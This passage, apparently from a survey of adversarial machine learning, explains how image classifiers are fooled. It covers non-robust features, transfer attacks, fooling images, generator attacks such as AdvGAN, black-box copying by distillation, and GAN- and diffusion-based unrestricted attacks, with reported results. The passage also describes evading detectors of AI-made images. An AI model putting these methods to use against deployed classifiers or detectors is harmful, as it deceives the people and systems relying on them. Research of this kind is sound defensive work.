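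The sphere experiment shows convincingly that testing on random inputs can miss errors that an attacker will find. It also shows that vulnerability is not always inevitable. A simpler network suited to the task learned to separate the spheres perfectly with unlimited training data, but not with only a million examples. Researchers have proposed that too little data can by itself cause vulnerability.

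### Patterns that people do not use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that many adversarial changes exploit patterns that do help predict the correct label. A photograph of a cat contains ears and whiskers, but it may also contain faint patterns that people don't notice and that are more common in cat photographs than in others. Training a classifier only for accuracy does not favor ears over any other pattern that predicts the label.

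They call a pattern robust if it still predicts the label after the most damaging change within the bound, and non-robust if an attacker can erase or reverse the connection. To find out whether non-robust patterns are useful on their own, they ran the following experiment on CIFAR-10:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier.
2. For each training image, they picked a new class. In one version they picked it at random, and in another they always took the next class on the list.
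3. They used 100 steps of projected gradient descent to change the image slightly until the classifier gave it the new class. The limit was a straight-line distance of 0.5, which comes to about 0.009 per value if spread evenly.
4. They labelled the altered image with the new class. To a person, the resulting collection looked mislabelled, with a picture of a dog marked "frog", for example.
5. They trained a new classifier on this collection in the ordinary way and tested it on normal images with correct labels.

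They repeated the experiment on ImageNet photographs of animals, which they sorted into nine groups such as dogs, birds and fish.

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on ImageNet animals |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random new class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, next class on the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score about 10%. The last row is the most striking because every visible dog in that version had the same wrong label, "frog". A network that had learned from the visible animals would have called each dog in the test set a frog and scored close to zero. The new networks must have learned mainly from the small changes, and what they learned also worked on ordinary photographs.

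In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the CIFAR-10 training images to keep mainly the patterns that an adversarially trained network used. Ordinary training on these images produced a classifier with 85.4% accuracy on normal test images and 48.2% under a mild attack. Ordinary training on the original images produced one with 95.3% accuracy on normal test images and 4.5% under attack. The training method was the same in both cases, so the weakness depends partly on the data.

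These experiments show that adversarial changes can carry useful information, but not that they always do. Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples from which a new network could learn nothing useful, and Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples may have other causes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the non-robust patterns are useful more broadly, since the original study extracted them from classifiers trained on labelled images.

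The linear and non-robust explanations are compatible. Near-linearity explains why many small changes can add up to a large effect, and non-robust patterns explain why a network gives weight to those particular changes.

### Why one example fools several networks

An adversarial example made for one network often fools another, an effect researchers call transfer. Szegedy and colleagues split 60,000 handwritten digits into two halves and trained networks on each. They altered test digits to deceive a network trained on the first half. The smallest changes that worked fooled a network of a different design trained on the same half 26% of the time, and a network trained on the other half 6% of the time. When they enlarged the changes by more than half, the rates rose to 98% and 43%. Random noise of the larger size caused errors less than 3% of the time.

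If adversarial examples were scattered at random, it would be hard to explain why those that fool one network often transfer to another. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that different networks all come to resemble the same linear classifier. In their tests, when a deep network and a simple linear one both misclassified an altered digit, they assigned it to the same wrong class 84.6% of the time.

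Non-robust patterns may explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool others. Networks trained on similar data tend to learn the same patterns, and a change that imitates a pattern will affect every network that uses it. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five network designs on the "next class" images, which had been altered to deceive one particular network, and measuring how well each design then classified normal images. The designs that did best were also the ones most often fooled by adversarial examples made for that first network.

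Results from adversarially trained networks fit this account. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attacks classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. It still classified 86.0% correctly when the images were altered to deceive an ordinarily trained copy, presumably because it had stopped relying on the patterns that the copy used. Images altered to deceive a second adversarially trained network lowered the first network's accuracy to 64.2%. Nakkiran's examples also fit this account, since they did not transfer and a new network trained on them learned nothing useful.

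Transfer makes black-box attacks practical, because an attacker can train a substitute network on similar data, create inputs that fool it, and use them against the real target. Averaging the predictions of several networks gives little protection. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this with 12 networks and found that the average misclassified 87.9% of the altered digits when the attack targeted only one network, compared with 91.1% when it targeted all 12.

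### Confident labels for meaningless images

Classifiers can also confidently label images in which people recognize nothing. These fooling images have no correct label, so they are not adversarial examples in the usual sense.

Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune drew attention to generated images that fool classifiers in 2014. They used an evolutionary search, which makes random changes to a collection of images and keeps those that raise the classifier's confidence in a chosen class. One version of the search evolved regular patterns, which AlexNet classified with a median confidence of 88%. Another version changed pixels independently and reached a median of only 22%.

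Goodfellow and colleagues replied that such an elaborate search was unnecessary. They fed random noise to a network trained on digits, and it gave some digit a probability above one half for 98% of the images, while their RBF network made no such mistakes. The linear explanation predicts the first network's errors, because a linear function gives its most extreme answers far from the training data.

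Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, showed that a simple search works on later networks too. It starts with a black image, changes one randomly chosen colour value of one pixel at a time, and keeps each change that raises the classifier's confidence in the chosen class. The search needs the confidence scores but not the network's parameters. They tried the search on AlexNet, ResNet-50 (a convolutional network from 2015) and ViT-B/16 (a transformer from 2020), with 50,000 attempts for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

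| Classifier | Median confidence | Classes for which the search succeeded | Median share of pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 96.9% | 89.1% | 2.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 98.0% | 96.0% | 1.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 99.6% | 100% | 3.6% |

The newest of the three was the easiest to fool. All three are standard research models, so the results do not show how the best image models of 2026 would do. Gupta and colleagues also repeated the older search that changes pixels independently. They allowed 50,000 attempts per class instead of 8,000, and AlexNet's median confidence in the resulting images rose to 99.9%, so the weak result from 2014 was mostly due to the short search.

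They then added a 1,001st class for fooling images and retrained each classifier to recognise it. With three times as many attempts, the new search still succeeded for 93% of classes on AlexNet, 94% on ResNet-50 and 100% on ViT-B/16. Retraining did help ResNet-50 against the older pixel search, whose success rate fell from 96% to 35%. But they retrained only the last layer of each network, which is a weak defence, and retraining the whole network might have worked better.

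Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, connect ordinary adversarial examples with images generated from random noise. They adjusted the noise along the gradient until a CIFAR-10 classifier was more than 90% confident of a chosen class. By one common measure, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. If the images that a network classifies with confidence as "cat" fill nearly the whole space, any photograph of a dog must be close to one of them.

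If this explanation is right, networks with smaller regions of confident labels should be harder to fool, and Salvatore and colleagues found that pattern across 18 networks. Even for the most robust networks, the confidently labeled images varied in about 250 directions. But the method may produce part of the pattern. The search starts from random noise, which varies in every direction, and stops as soon as the network is confident. An easily fooled network becomes confident after small changes, so its images stay nearly as varied as the noise. The measured size of the region therefore partly reflects how easy the network is to fool, and the results do not show that the region's size is the cause.

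The effect also occurs in CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a written description. Real photographs typically score about 0.3 against a vague description such as "an image of a cat". Salvatore and colleagues produced images that looked like noise but scored at least 0.6, for real descriptions and for a string of random letters. Among the CIFAR-10 networks, only the most robust turned noise into something people could recognise, and only for a few classes, such as horses, dogs and deer.

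## Training a generator to add deceptive changes to an input

An attacker with many images to alter can train a generator to produce the changes instead of running a gradient attack on each image. Altering a new image then takes a single forward pass through the generator, without computing any gradients.

Training the generator is a fixed cost, so it pays off only if the attacker uses the generator often enough. Awad, Elhady and colleagues (2026), in *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks*, calculate the number of images at which it breaks even:

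N = T/(t_a − t_g)

T is the time needed to train the generator, t_a is the time a gradient attack takes per image, and t_g is the time the generator takes per image. The tests covered four detectors of AI-made images. For the detector that was slowest to attack, training the generator took about 2.7 hours. The generator then took 13 milliseconds per image, compared with 15.8 seconds for a gradient attack, so it saved time overall after 608 images. For the detector that was fastest to attack, training took just 47 minutes, but the gradient attack took 0.37 seconds per image, so the generator saved time overall only after 7,956 images.

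### Adversarial Transformation Networks

Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, trained a network to turn an image x into an altered image x′ that a classifier f would give a chosen wrong label t. Their loss has two parts:

β · L_X(x′, x) + L_Y(f(x′), r(f(x), t))

L_X measures how far the altered image is from the original. L_Y measures how far the classifier's output on the altered image is from a desired output, r. The weight β sets how much similarity to the original counts.

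Baluja and Fischer computed the desired output from the classifier's output for the original image. They raised the target label's value to 1.5 times the largest value, then rescaled all the values to add up to 1. Suppose the classifier gives a handwritten 3 a probability of 0.80 for "3", 0.15 for "8" and 0.05 for "7", and the target is "7". The value for "7" becomes 1.20, and rescaling gives 0.56 for "7", 0.37 for "3" and 0.07 for "8". The other labels keep their order, so a small change to the image can be enough to produce the desired output. The method doesn't require correct labels, because the desired output comes from the classifier itself.

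They trained a separate network for each target digit, using three designs. With β = 0.01, the classifier gave the target label to between 62% and 69% of the altered digits, depending on the design. With β = 0.001, it did so for 89% to 96%, but the digits looked less like the originals.

The changes to photographs varied widely. One network added orange dots to a dog's face, and the classifier labelled the dog a volcano. Another added nearly the same faint piece of a soccer ball to every picture.

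The networks worked poorly on classifiers they had not trained against. One set of altered digits succeeded 82.5% of the time against the original classifier, but only 7.7% to 28.9% of the time against four others. The rate was just 15.7% against one of the four that differed from the original only in its random starting weights. When Baluja and Fischer trained against three classifiers at once, success on the remaining two rose to 34.7% and 64.1%.

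### AdvGAN's three networks and three losses

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, added a discriminator to this approach and called the result AdvGAN. It consists of three networks:

- The generator, G, takes an original image x rather than a latent vector. It returns a perturbation, G(x), which the attacker adds to the image.
- The discriminator, D, receives original and altered images and estimates the probability that each is an original.
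- The target classifier, f, labels the altered image. Its parameters stay fixed throughout.

The generator's training lowers a weighted sum of three losses:

L = L_adv + αL_GAN + βL_hinge

L_adv measures how well the altered image fools the classifier, using the classifier's usual loss with the attacker's target label in place of the correct one. L_GAN is the GAN objective, log D(x) + log(1 − D(x + G(x))), which is low when the discriminator D classifies altered images as originals. L_hinge keeps the perturbation G(x) small. It equals max(0, ‖G(x)‖₂ − c), which is zero until the perturbation's Euclidean length exceeds a limit c and then grows with the excess.

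This example uses made-up numbers to show how the losses interact. The original is a handwritten 3, the target label is "8", α and β are both 1, and c is 3.

| | No change | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's probability of "8" | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| L_adv | 6.91 | 2.30 | 0.22 |
| Discriminator's output, original and altered | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.6 and 0.4 |
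| L_GAN | −1.39 | −0.33 | −1.02 |
| Length of the perturbation | 0 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| L_hinge | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total | 5.52 | 2.47 | −0.80 |

Leaving the 3 unchanged gives the best values for L_GAN and L_hinge, but the classifier still labels it a 3, so L_adv is very high. Early in training, the generator might add a grey smear that makes "8" more likely but is too large and easy for the discriminator to detect. Backpropagation through both the classifier and the discriminator then shows which pixels to adjust. Later, the change might be slightly darker strokes that raise the probability of "8" and still look like handwriting.

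In their experiments, Xiao and colleagues replaced cross-entropy in L_adv with a loss that drops to zero once the classifier ranks the target label first. Raising the classifier's confidence further doesn't reduce this loss, so the generator can then be trained mainly to make the change small and realistic. L_hinge only discourages large changes, so for a fair comparison they also held every attack to the same limit per pixel, 0.3 for handwritten digits and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

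They then removed parts of the loss to see what each contributed. On digits, the generator trained with the full loss fooled the classifier 98.3% of the time. Without the discriminator, the rate was 91.1%, and it fell to 86.2% when they also replaced L_hinge with the plain length of the perturbation, which is close to what Baluja and Fischer had used.

L_hinge probably works better than penalizing plain length because it doesn't penalize changes that are already small enough. The discriminator's benefit is more surprising, since requiring altered inputs to look real further constrains the attack. Xiao and colleagues give only one figure for each version, so part of the difference could be due to chance variation between training runs.

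### Copying a target that the attacker cannot open

To train the generator, the attacker needs gradients from the target classifier and therefore access to its parameters. After training, the generator works without access to the classifier. Xiao and colleagues call this a semi-white-box attack. It succeeded 99.3% of the time against a Wide ResNet, a large convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10.

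An attacker who never gets the parameters can train a local copy of the target by distillation and attack the copy. The simpler version is static:

1. Collect images that were not in the target's training set, send them to the target and record its answers.
2. Train the copy to give the same answers.
3. Train the generator against the finished copy.

In the dynamic version, the copy and the generator develop together. Each round has two steps:

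1. Train the generator and discriminator against the current copy.
2. Send the newly altered images to the target, and train the copy on the target's answers to both the original and the altered images.

| Target | Success with static copying | Success with dynamic copying |
|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier A | 30.7% | 93.4% |
| Digit classifier B | 66.6% | 90.1% |
| Digit classifier C | 87.3% | 94.0% |
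| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 10.3% | 78.5% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 13.3% | 81.8% |

The gap arises because a static copy learns the target's behaviour only on ordinary images. Two networks can give the same label to nearly every ordinary image of a 3 but different labels to a 3 with an unusual pattern added. A generator trained against the copy learns to add patterns that fool the copy but may not fool the target.

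Dynamic copying corrects these disagreements. Suppose the generator finds a pattern that makes the copy output "8" while the target still outputs "3". In the next step, the copy trains on that altered image with the target's output, "3", as the label. The pattern then stops working, and the generator has to find another. A pattern that fools both networks keeps working, because the target's output matches the copy's.

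The copy's design also affected the results for digits. Xiao and colleagues gave it the same design as classifier C, the digit classifier on which static copying worked best. An attacker would usually have to guess the target's design, so the figures for A and B are more realistic. Dynamic copying largely removed the disadvantage of a mismatched design, but it needs new answers from the target in every round. The target's owner could limit the number of queries or notice an unusual stream of them.

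### Speed and visibility

Xiao and colleagues measured how long each attack took to alter 1,000 images. AdvGAN took less than 0.01 seconds, the fast gradient sign method took 0.06 seconds, and an attack that searches for the best perturbation for each image took more than three hours. The AdvGAN time does not include training the generator.

The generator can be faster than even a one-step gradient attack because it needs no backward pass, which halves the number of operations per weight. If the generator and the target network have similar designs, the generator should be faster unless it has more than about twice as many weights.

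Yu, Song and Lu (2019), in *Generating Adversarial Examples With Conditional Generative Adversarial Net*, found a similar speed advantage with a generator that also makes the digit it alters. It took 13 milliseconds per image, compared with 53 for the fast gradient sign method. Those 53 milliseconds are almost 900 times the per-image time that Xiao and colleagues measured for the same method. Hardware and the number of images processed at once probably account for most of the difference, so such timings are comparable only within one experiment.

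To test whether people notice the changes, Xiao and colleagues altered 100 photographs, all of which fooled Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. Fifty online workers saw pairs of original and altered photographs for two seconds each and chose the more realistic photograph in each pair. They picked the altered one in 49.4% of 500 choices, about what guessing would give.

This test is only weak evidence about the discriminator's effect, though, because no pixel value changed by more than 0.01, which is less than three of the 255 brightness steps. People would probably miss almost any change that small, including one from a gradient attack. The digit experiments allowed changes 30 times as large, where a discriminator can make more of a difference, but the human test did not include them.

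### Results against adversarially trained classifiers

Xiao and colleagues also tested AdvGAN on classifiers with three kinds of adversarial training. Its success rate fell to between 5.6% and 29.5%. It still outperformed both the fast gradient sign method and the slow search in 14 of 15 comparisons, though often by only a few percentage points.

For these figures, Xiao and colleagues assumed that the attacker did not know about the defence, so they trained each generator against an undefended classifier and then tested its images on the defended one. Training against the defended classifier would probably have raised the success rates. However, some of the successes on CIFAR-10 may have been ordinary mistakes, since the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues misclassified 12.7% of unaltered images.

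A public challenge run by Mądry's group was a harder test, because Xiao and colleagues could train the generator directly against the group's robust digit classifier.

| Attack with access to the parameters | Accuracy that remained |
|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 95.23% |
| Projected gradient descent | 93.66% |
| Slow search for each image | 91.69% |
| AdvGAN | 88.93% |

AdvGAN caused errors on about 11% of the digits, compared with 6% for projected gradient descent. Testing the classifier only with projected gradient descent would therefore have overestimated its robustness. But the classifier still got almost nine in ten digits right, so a generator did not defeat adversarial training even under these favourable conditions. Without access to the parameters, AdvGAN reduced accuracy only to 92.76%, but this was the best black-box result submitted to the challenge at the time.

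### Making the changes work on unseen classifiers

Much of the later research has aimed to fool classifiers that the attacker cannot inspect or query. Attackers usually train the generator against a surrogate, a public classifier that stands in for the target, and rely on the deceptive changes also working on the target. Many of these methods have no discriminator to make the images look real and instead limit each pixel change to the perturbation bound.

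*Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) improved transfer by changing the loss. Earlier generators lowered the classifier's score for the correct label on the altered image. The new loss, called relativistic cross-entropy, uses the difference between the scores for the altered and original images.

Suppose a classifier with two labels scores an original photograph 10 for "cat" and 4 for "dog". After some training, the generator's altered version scores 5 and 6, so the attack already works. Ordinary cross-entropy on those scores is 1.31, and its gradient with respect to the "cat" score is −0.73. Applying cross-entropy to the changes from the original scores, −5 for "cat" and +2 for "dog", gives a loss of 7.00 and a gradient of nearly −1. Training on these changes therefore continues to push the scores apart strongly after the label has changed, and a larger margin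 makes the altered photograph more likely to fool another classifier too.

With a generator trained on paintings, the relativistic loss raised the share of changed labels on ImageNet photographs from 66.5% to 75.2% for one unseen classifier and from 79.2% to 87.0% for another. The generator needed no labels for the paintings and never trained on ordinary photographs, but its surrogate was an ImageNet classifier. When the surrogate was instead a network for reading chest X-rays, the generator trained on paintings changed only 29.0% of labels on the first classifier, and one trained on the X-rays changed 20.5%. Random noise changed 17.1%. Some deceptive patterns carry over between very different kinds of image, but a surrogate trained for the same task as the target is far more useful.

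Another improvement was to attack the surrogate's middle layers instead of its final output. The final layer depends on how that network separates the categories, while the middle layers detect textures and shapes that many other networks also detect. Two such methods, LTP and BIA, train the generator to make a middle layer's output for the altered image as different as possible from its output for the original.

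Nakka and Alahi (2025) found in *NAT* that LTP, one such generator, added nearly the same circular texture to every image. It strongly affected only a few of the 512 units in the layer it attacked, and left 424 almost unchanged. A target classifier that relies little on circular textures would be hard to fool this way. Nakka and Alahi therefore briefly trained a separate generator for each unit, then fully trained the 40 most promising.

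They tested the generators on 41 ImageNet classifiers, with changes to the input bounded by 10/255, and compared the results with those of GAP, an early method that attacks the final answer, and the relativistic generator from 2019. The table gives the average share of labels that changed.

| Generator | 16 convolutional networks | 7 transformers | 18 hybrid or efficient networks |
|---|---|---|---|
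| GAP | 59.2% | 16.0% | 27.2% |
| Relativistic loss | 60.9% | 17.9% | 34.2% |
| BIA | 64.8% | 18.9% | 32.7% |
| LTP | 71.5% | 15.5% | 35.4% |
| NAT, one generator | 84.0% | 25.0% | 53.6% |
| NAT, best of 10 generators | 93.9% | 44.9% | 74.1% |

The surrogate in these tests was VGG-16, a convolutional network from 2014, which helps to explain why transformers were the hardest to fool. The last row is also based on an attacker who can try ten versions of each image and needs only one to work. This requires ten trained generators and a way to tell which attempt succeeded, which reduces the method's efficiency advantage.

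Other generators are designed to transfer to different subjects. *FACL-Attack* (2024) targets patterns of medium fineness, which vary less between kinds of images than very coarse or very fine ones. *Prompt-Driven Contrastive Learning for Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2024) also uses written descriptions, through CLIP, to guide the generator. Nakka and Alahi compared several generators on classifiers for bird species, car models and aircraft types, which averaged 90.8% accuracy on unaltered images. Accuracy fell to 69.8% under GAP, 44.1% under FACL-Attack and 40.9% under a single NAT generator.

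### How generators compare with other attacks in 2026

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested more than a hundred transfer attacks under the same conditions, with a perturbation bound of 16/255. LTP was the best of seven generators. It made four convolutional networks misclassify 98% to 100% of images and the transformer ViT misclassify 53.5%. The fast gradient sign method, using one of those convolutional networks as its surrogate, made ViT misclassify only 11.9%.

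A gradient attack that first retrains its surrogate was stronger overall than the generators. Its success rate, averaged over eight ordinary classifiers and five defences, was 86.4%, compared with 75.1% for the generator LTP. Wang and colleagues warn that comparing different types of attack can mislead, partly because attackers can combine the types.

Adversarial training was still effective in this benchmark. The seven generators caused error rates of 38% to 46% on an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier. The fast gradient sign method, a far weaker attack on most of the other classifiers, caused a similar error rate of 40.0%. This suggests that the classifier would have made most of these errors without an attack.

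Targeted attacks have to produce one particular wrong label, which ordinary mistakes seldom match. *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (2021) trained a generator to alter images so that the surrogate, the network it was trained against, gave outputs similar to those for a collection of images from the target class, rather than only pushing images across one network's class boundary. In one benchmark, it succeeded 71.8% of the time on VGG-16 and 8.0% on ViT. A later generator, M3D, trains against two classifiers and reduces the disagreement between them, which raised those rates to 89.2% and 32.5%. Both generators succeeded only 0.2% of the time on an adversarially trained classifier.

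Awad and colleagues also found that a generator can be fast but transfer less well than gradient attacks. The detectors in their study caught about 90% of AI-made images before any attack. When the attacker had access to the detector, the generator cut this to 0.7%, about as low as two gradient attacks did. On detectors it had not trained against, the generator cut the rate only to 68%, compared with 46% and 51% for the gradient attacks.

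Researchers have also applied the method to other kinds of data, such as measurements over time in *GENADA* (2026). *Beyond Random Starts* (Shahgir, Khan and colleagues, 2026) combines a generator with gradient attacks on models that process both images and text. Gradient attacks usually start from random noise and need hundreds of steps per image. The paper's generator, SPARK, improves a perturbation over a few forward passes, and a gradient attack then continues from there. This gave higher success rates with fewer gradient steps, including on kinds of image the generator had not been trained on.

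## Generating deceptive inputs from scratch

AdvGAN and its successors make small changes to an existing image, but an attacker with a good image generator doesn't need one. The generator can produce any number of new handwritten 3s, for example, and the attacker only has to find one that the target classifier gets wrong.

### A definition without a bound

Song and colleagues define such images with the help of a human judge, called the oracle. Let o(x) be the label a person would give an image x, and let O be the set of images that look realistic enough for a person to label. The unrestricted adversarial examples of a classifier f are

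A_u = {x in O : o(x) ≠ f(x)}

Bounded adversarial examples are a special case that meets this condition and one more: they must lie within ε of a correctly classified test image with the same true label. A 3 in handwriting unlike any in the test set can be an unrestricted adversarial example but not a bounded one.

Neither definition requires an attacker. A classifier with 98.4% accuracy on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, misclassifies 160 of the 10,000 test images. If people can read those digits, all 160 are unrestricted adversarial examples, even though nobody made them to deceive it.

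### Searching a generator's latent space

Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, searched for deceptive images by changing a GAN's latent vector instead of the pixels. Small changes to pixels look like speckle, whereas a small change to the latent vector might thicken a pen stroke. They trained a GAN on unlabelled images, and then trained another network, the inverter, to work backwards from an image to a latent vector that reproduces it. The search for a deceptive version of an image goes like this:

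1. Use the inverter to find the image's latent vector, z′.
2. Draw 5,000 random vectors close to z′, turn each into an image and ask the classifier to label it.
3. If every label is the same as the original's, widen the range slightly and draw again.
4. Otherwise, keep the image whose vector is closest to z′.

A second version, which starts with a wide range and narrows it, is about four times faster. Neither version uses gradients, so the method also works on classifiers that have none, such as random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees.

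More accurate classifiers were harder to fool. Changing the prediction of a random forest with 90.5% accuracy on MNIST took an average move of 1.24 in latent space, compared with 1.61 for LeNet, a small convolutional network with 98.7% accuracy. The average distance also rose with accuracy across 80 other classifiers.

The method can also alter sentences. One classifier correctly labeled "The man is walking his dog" as contradicting a statement that a man in jean shorts is grilling. After the search changed the sentence to "The man is walking by the dog", the classifier labeled it as implied by the statement about grilling.

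This search's weakness is that it compares two of the classifier's answers without checking either against the oracle. If the search turns a 5 into a genuine 3, the classifier is right to change its answer. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they assume small latent changes preserve the class, but some of their examples cast doubt on this. To make a classifier call a church a tower, the search sharpened the roof, narrowed the building or turned a tree into a tower. In a pilot study, people said that 71% of the digits made to fool LeNet looked handwritten, but they weren't asked which digit they saw.

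### Fooling the target while keeping the class

Song and colleagues reduced this problem by using a generator g(z, y), which takes a latent vector z and a label y and generates an image of class y. During training, an auxiliary classifier c labels the generated images, and the generator learns to produce images that c assigns to the requested class.

Suppose the attacker wants a 3 that the target classifier f labels "8". The attack has five steps:

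1. Train the generator, the discriminator and the auxiliary classifier on labelled digits.
2. Draw a random starting vector z⁰.
3. Keep all the networks fixed and adjust z by gradient descent to lower the loss L = L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂.
4. Keep the image g(z, 3) if the target labels it "8".
5. Ask people which digit they see.

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the three terms:

- **Fool the target.** L₀ = −log f(8 | g(z, 3)), which falls as the target becomes more confident that the image is an 8.
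- **Stay near the start.** L₁ is the average of max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0) over the entries of z. Each entry can move by ε at no cost. With ε = 0.1, an entry that moves from 0.50 to 0.75 contributes 0.15 to the average.
- **Keep the intended class.** L₂ = −log c(3 | g(z, 3)), which is low when the auxiliary classifier still recognises a 3.

Without the second term, every search for a given class might end at the same image. The third term helps only if the auxiliary classifier and the target make different mistakes. Since both are neural networks, Song and colleagues did not rely on this term and had people check the results.

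They attribute the search's success to near-linearity, as Goodfellow and colleagues did for bounded attacks, but here the many small changes are to the latent vector instead of the pixels.

A second version of the attack also adds a small adjustable change to each pixel of the generated image. Ordinary bounded attacks are a special case of this version, in which a numbered list of test images replaces the GAN and the search must stay on one image, adjusting only the pixel changes.

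### Tests on certified classifiers

Song and colleagues attacked two MNIST classifiers with certified defences. For each classifier, they generated 1,000 misclassified images of each digit. Five online workers labelled each image or said that it showed no digit, and the majority vote determined the label. On real MNIST digits, the same procedure gave the correct label 99.6% of the time.

| Certified defence | Generated images that people put in the intended class | Highest possible success of a bounded attack, ε = 0.1 |
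|---|---|---|
| Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang | 86.6% | 35.0% |
| Kolter and Wong | 88.8% | 5.8% |

The rate was much lower for the digit 1, at 48.3% and 57.3%, perhaps because a single stroke cannot vary much before it stops looking like a 1.

The two percentages in each row measure different things. Among the images that fooled the classifier, the first is the share that showed what the attacker asked for, so it leaves out searches that failed to fool the classifier. The second is a limit on the share of real digits that a bounded attack could make the classifier get wrong. The first column therefore shows that the attack can produce many valid examples, but not that it is 15 times as effective as the best bounded attack on the second classifier.

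The results do not refute the certificates either, as Song and colleagues point out. A certificate covers one image and everything within 0.1 of it. If a misclassified 3 lay within that distance of a certified, correctly classified 3, the proof would be wrong, so the generated digits must lie outside the certified regions. A developer could also calculate a certificate for a generated digit, but if the classifier got that digit wrong, the certificate would only prove that nearby images get the same wrong answer.

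An attacker could also fool these classifiers by making larger pixel changes. Song and colleagues raised the bound on these changes, ε, to 0.31 for the first classifier and 0.2 for the second, until projected gradient descent succeeded 86.0% and 83.5% of the time. People spotted these altered digits more easily than the generated ones. Shown an altered digit beside a real one, they picked out the altered digit 92.9% and 87.6% of the time, compared with 76.8% and 78.2% for generated digits. Guessing would give 50%, so people could usually still tell a generated digit from a real one.

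Adversarial training also gave little protection. People confirmed the intended digit in 85.2% of the images generated to fool the robust MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, while the best published bounded attack fooled that network on 10.4% of real digits. People confirmed the intended label in 84.2% of the images generated to fool an adversarially trained classifier of house numbers, and in 91.1% for one that sorted celebrity photographs by gender.

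Song and colleagues chose these simple tasks partly because workers could label the images easily, and the GANs of 2018 generated digits and faces much better than complicated scenes. The attacker also had an advantage, because the generator learned from every available image, including the test images, while the classifiers learned only from the training images. Finally, the attack needs people to confirm its results, and five labels for each of 10,000 images come to 50,000 judgements per classifier.

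### Faster generation and less access

Running a separate search for each image is slow. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *AT-GAN*, trained a generator that produces deceptive images directly. They first train an ordinary class-conditional GAN, then make a copy of its generator and train the copy to lower

αL_a + βL_d

L_a is the target classifier's loss for the wrong label the attacker wants. L_d is the straight-line distance between the images that the copy and the original generator produce from the same latent vector and class, with a little random noise added to the original generator's image. After training, the copy turns any latent vector into an image intended to fool the target, without a search.

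AT-GAN had the highest success rate of the attacks in the paper against every adversarially trained MNIST classifier tested. Its loss term L_d keeps each deceptive digit close to an ordinary generated one, which makes the digit more likely to keep its intended label but limits how different the new images can be. When the weight on L_d, β, is very large, the method comes close to a bounded attack on generated images.

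Both methods need the target's gradients. *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries* (Na, Ji and Kim, 2022) describes an attack, *Latent-HSJA*, that needs only the target's top label for each image. An encoder first turns photographs of two people into latent vectors for StyleGAN2, a GAN that generates realistic faces. The attack then moves from the second person's vector towards the first person's, and accepts a step only if the classifier still labels the image as the second person. To choose each step, it finds the boundary between the two labels and tests random vectors nearby. The final image should look like the first person but have the second person's label.

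Na and colleagues used up to 20,000 queries per image to attack a face classifier with 307 identities. At $0.001 per query, the price they cite for one commercial service, 20,000 queries would cost $20. The attack always ends with the wrong label because it starts with one, so the useful measure is how closely the result resembles the first person.

They compared it with the same search in pixel space on a gender classifier. After 500 queries, the latent search had a similarity score of 0.77 and the pixel search had 0.55. After 20,000 queries, the pixel search was ahead, at 0.89 to 0.83. The comparison slightly favours the latent search because it measures similarity to StyleGAN2's reconstruction of the first person, not to the photograph itself.

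### Diffusion models replace GANs

Diffusion models produce better images than GANs, which is why later unrestricted attacks adopted them, according to *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* (2026). *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) lists 18 papers on diffusion-based attacks against image classifiers.

*AdvDiff* (Dai, Liang and Xiao, 2023) describes two problems with using GANs to generate adversarial images. A GAN learns to generate images from random latent vectors, but an attack moves the vector away from those used in training, so the image may be distorted. A latent vector also has few entries, so a large change to it can alter what the image shows. If an attacker wants an image of a mushroom that the target model will label as some other object, the generator may produce an image of that object instead. The target then labels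 the image correctly, but an automatic count records a successful attack.

AdvDiff spreads the push over the many denoising steps of a diffusion model. The model draws the requested class y while the attack steers it towards the wrong label yₐ:

x\*ₜ₋₁ = xₜ₋₁ + σₜ² · s · ∇ log f(yₐ | xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ₋₁ is the partly denoised image, σₜ is the amount of noise at that step and s sets the strength of the attack. The gradient shows how to change the image so that the target assigns yₐ a higher probability. It has little effect in the early steps, because the target cannot reliably classify an image that is mostly noise. Once the image is finished, AdvDiff also uses the target's output to adjust the starting noise, then generates the image again. It repeats this up to five times for ImageNet images. The diffusion model needs no retraining.

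Dai and colleagues tested the attack on ResNet-50 and measured image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of a set of images with those of a reference set. A lower FID is better.

| Attack | Success on ordinary ResNet-50 | Success after adversarial training | FID without and with attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search by Song and colleagues, with a newer GAN | 96.8% | 81.5% | 19.3 and 25.4 |
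| DiffAttack | 92.8% | 88.4% | 12.3 and 20.5 |
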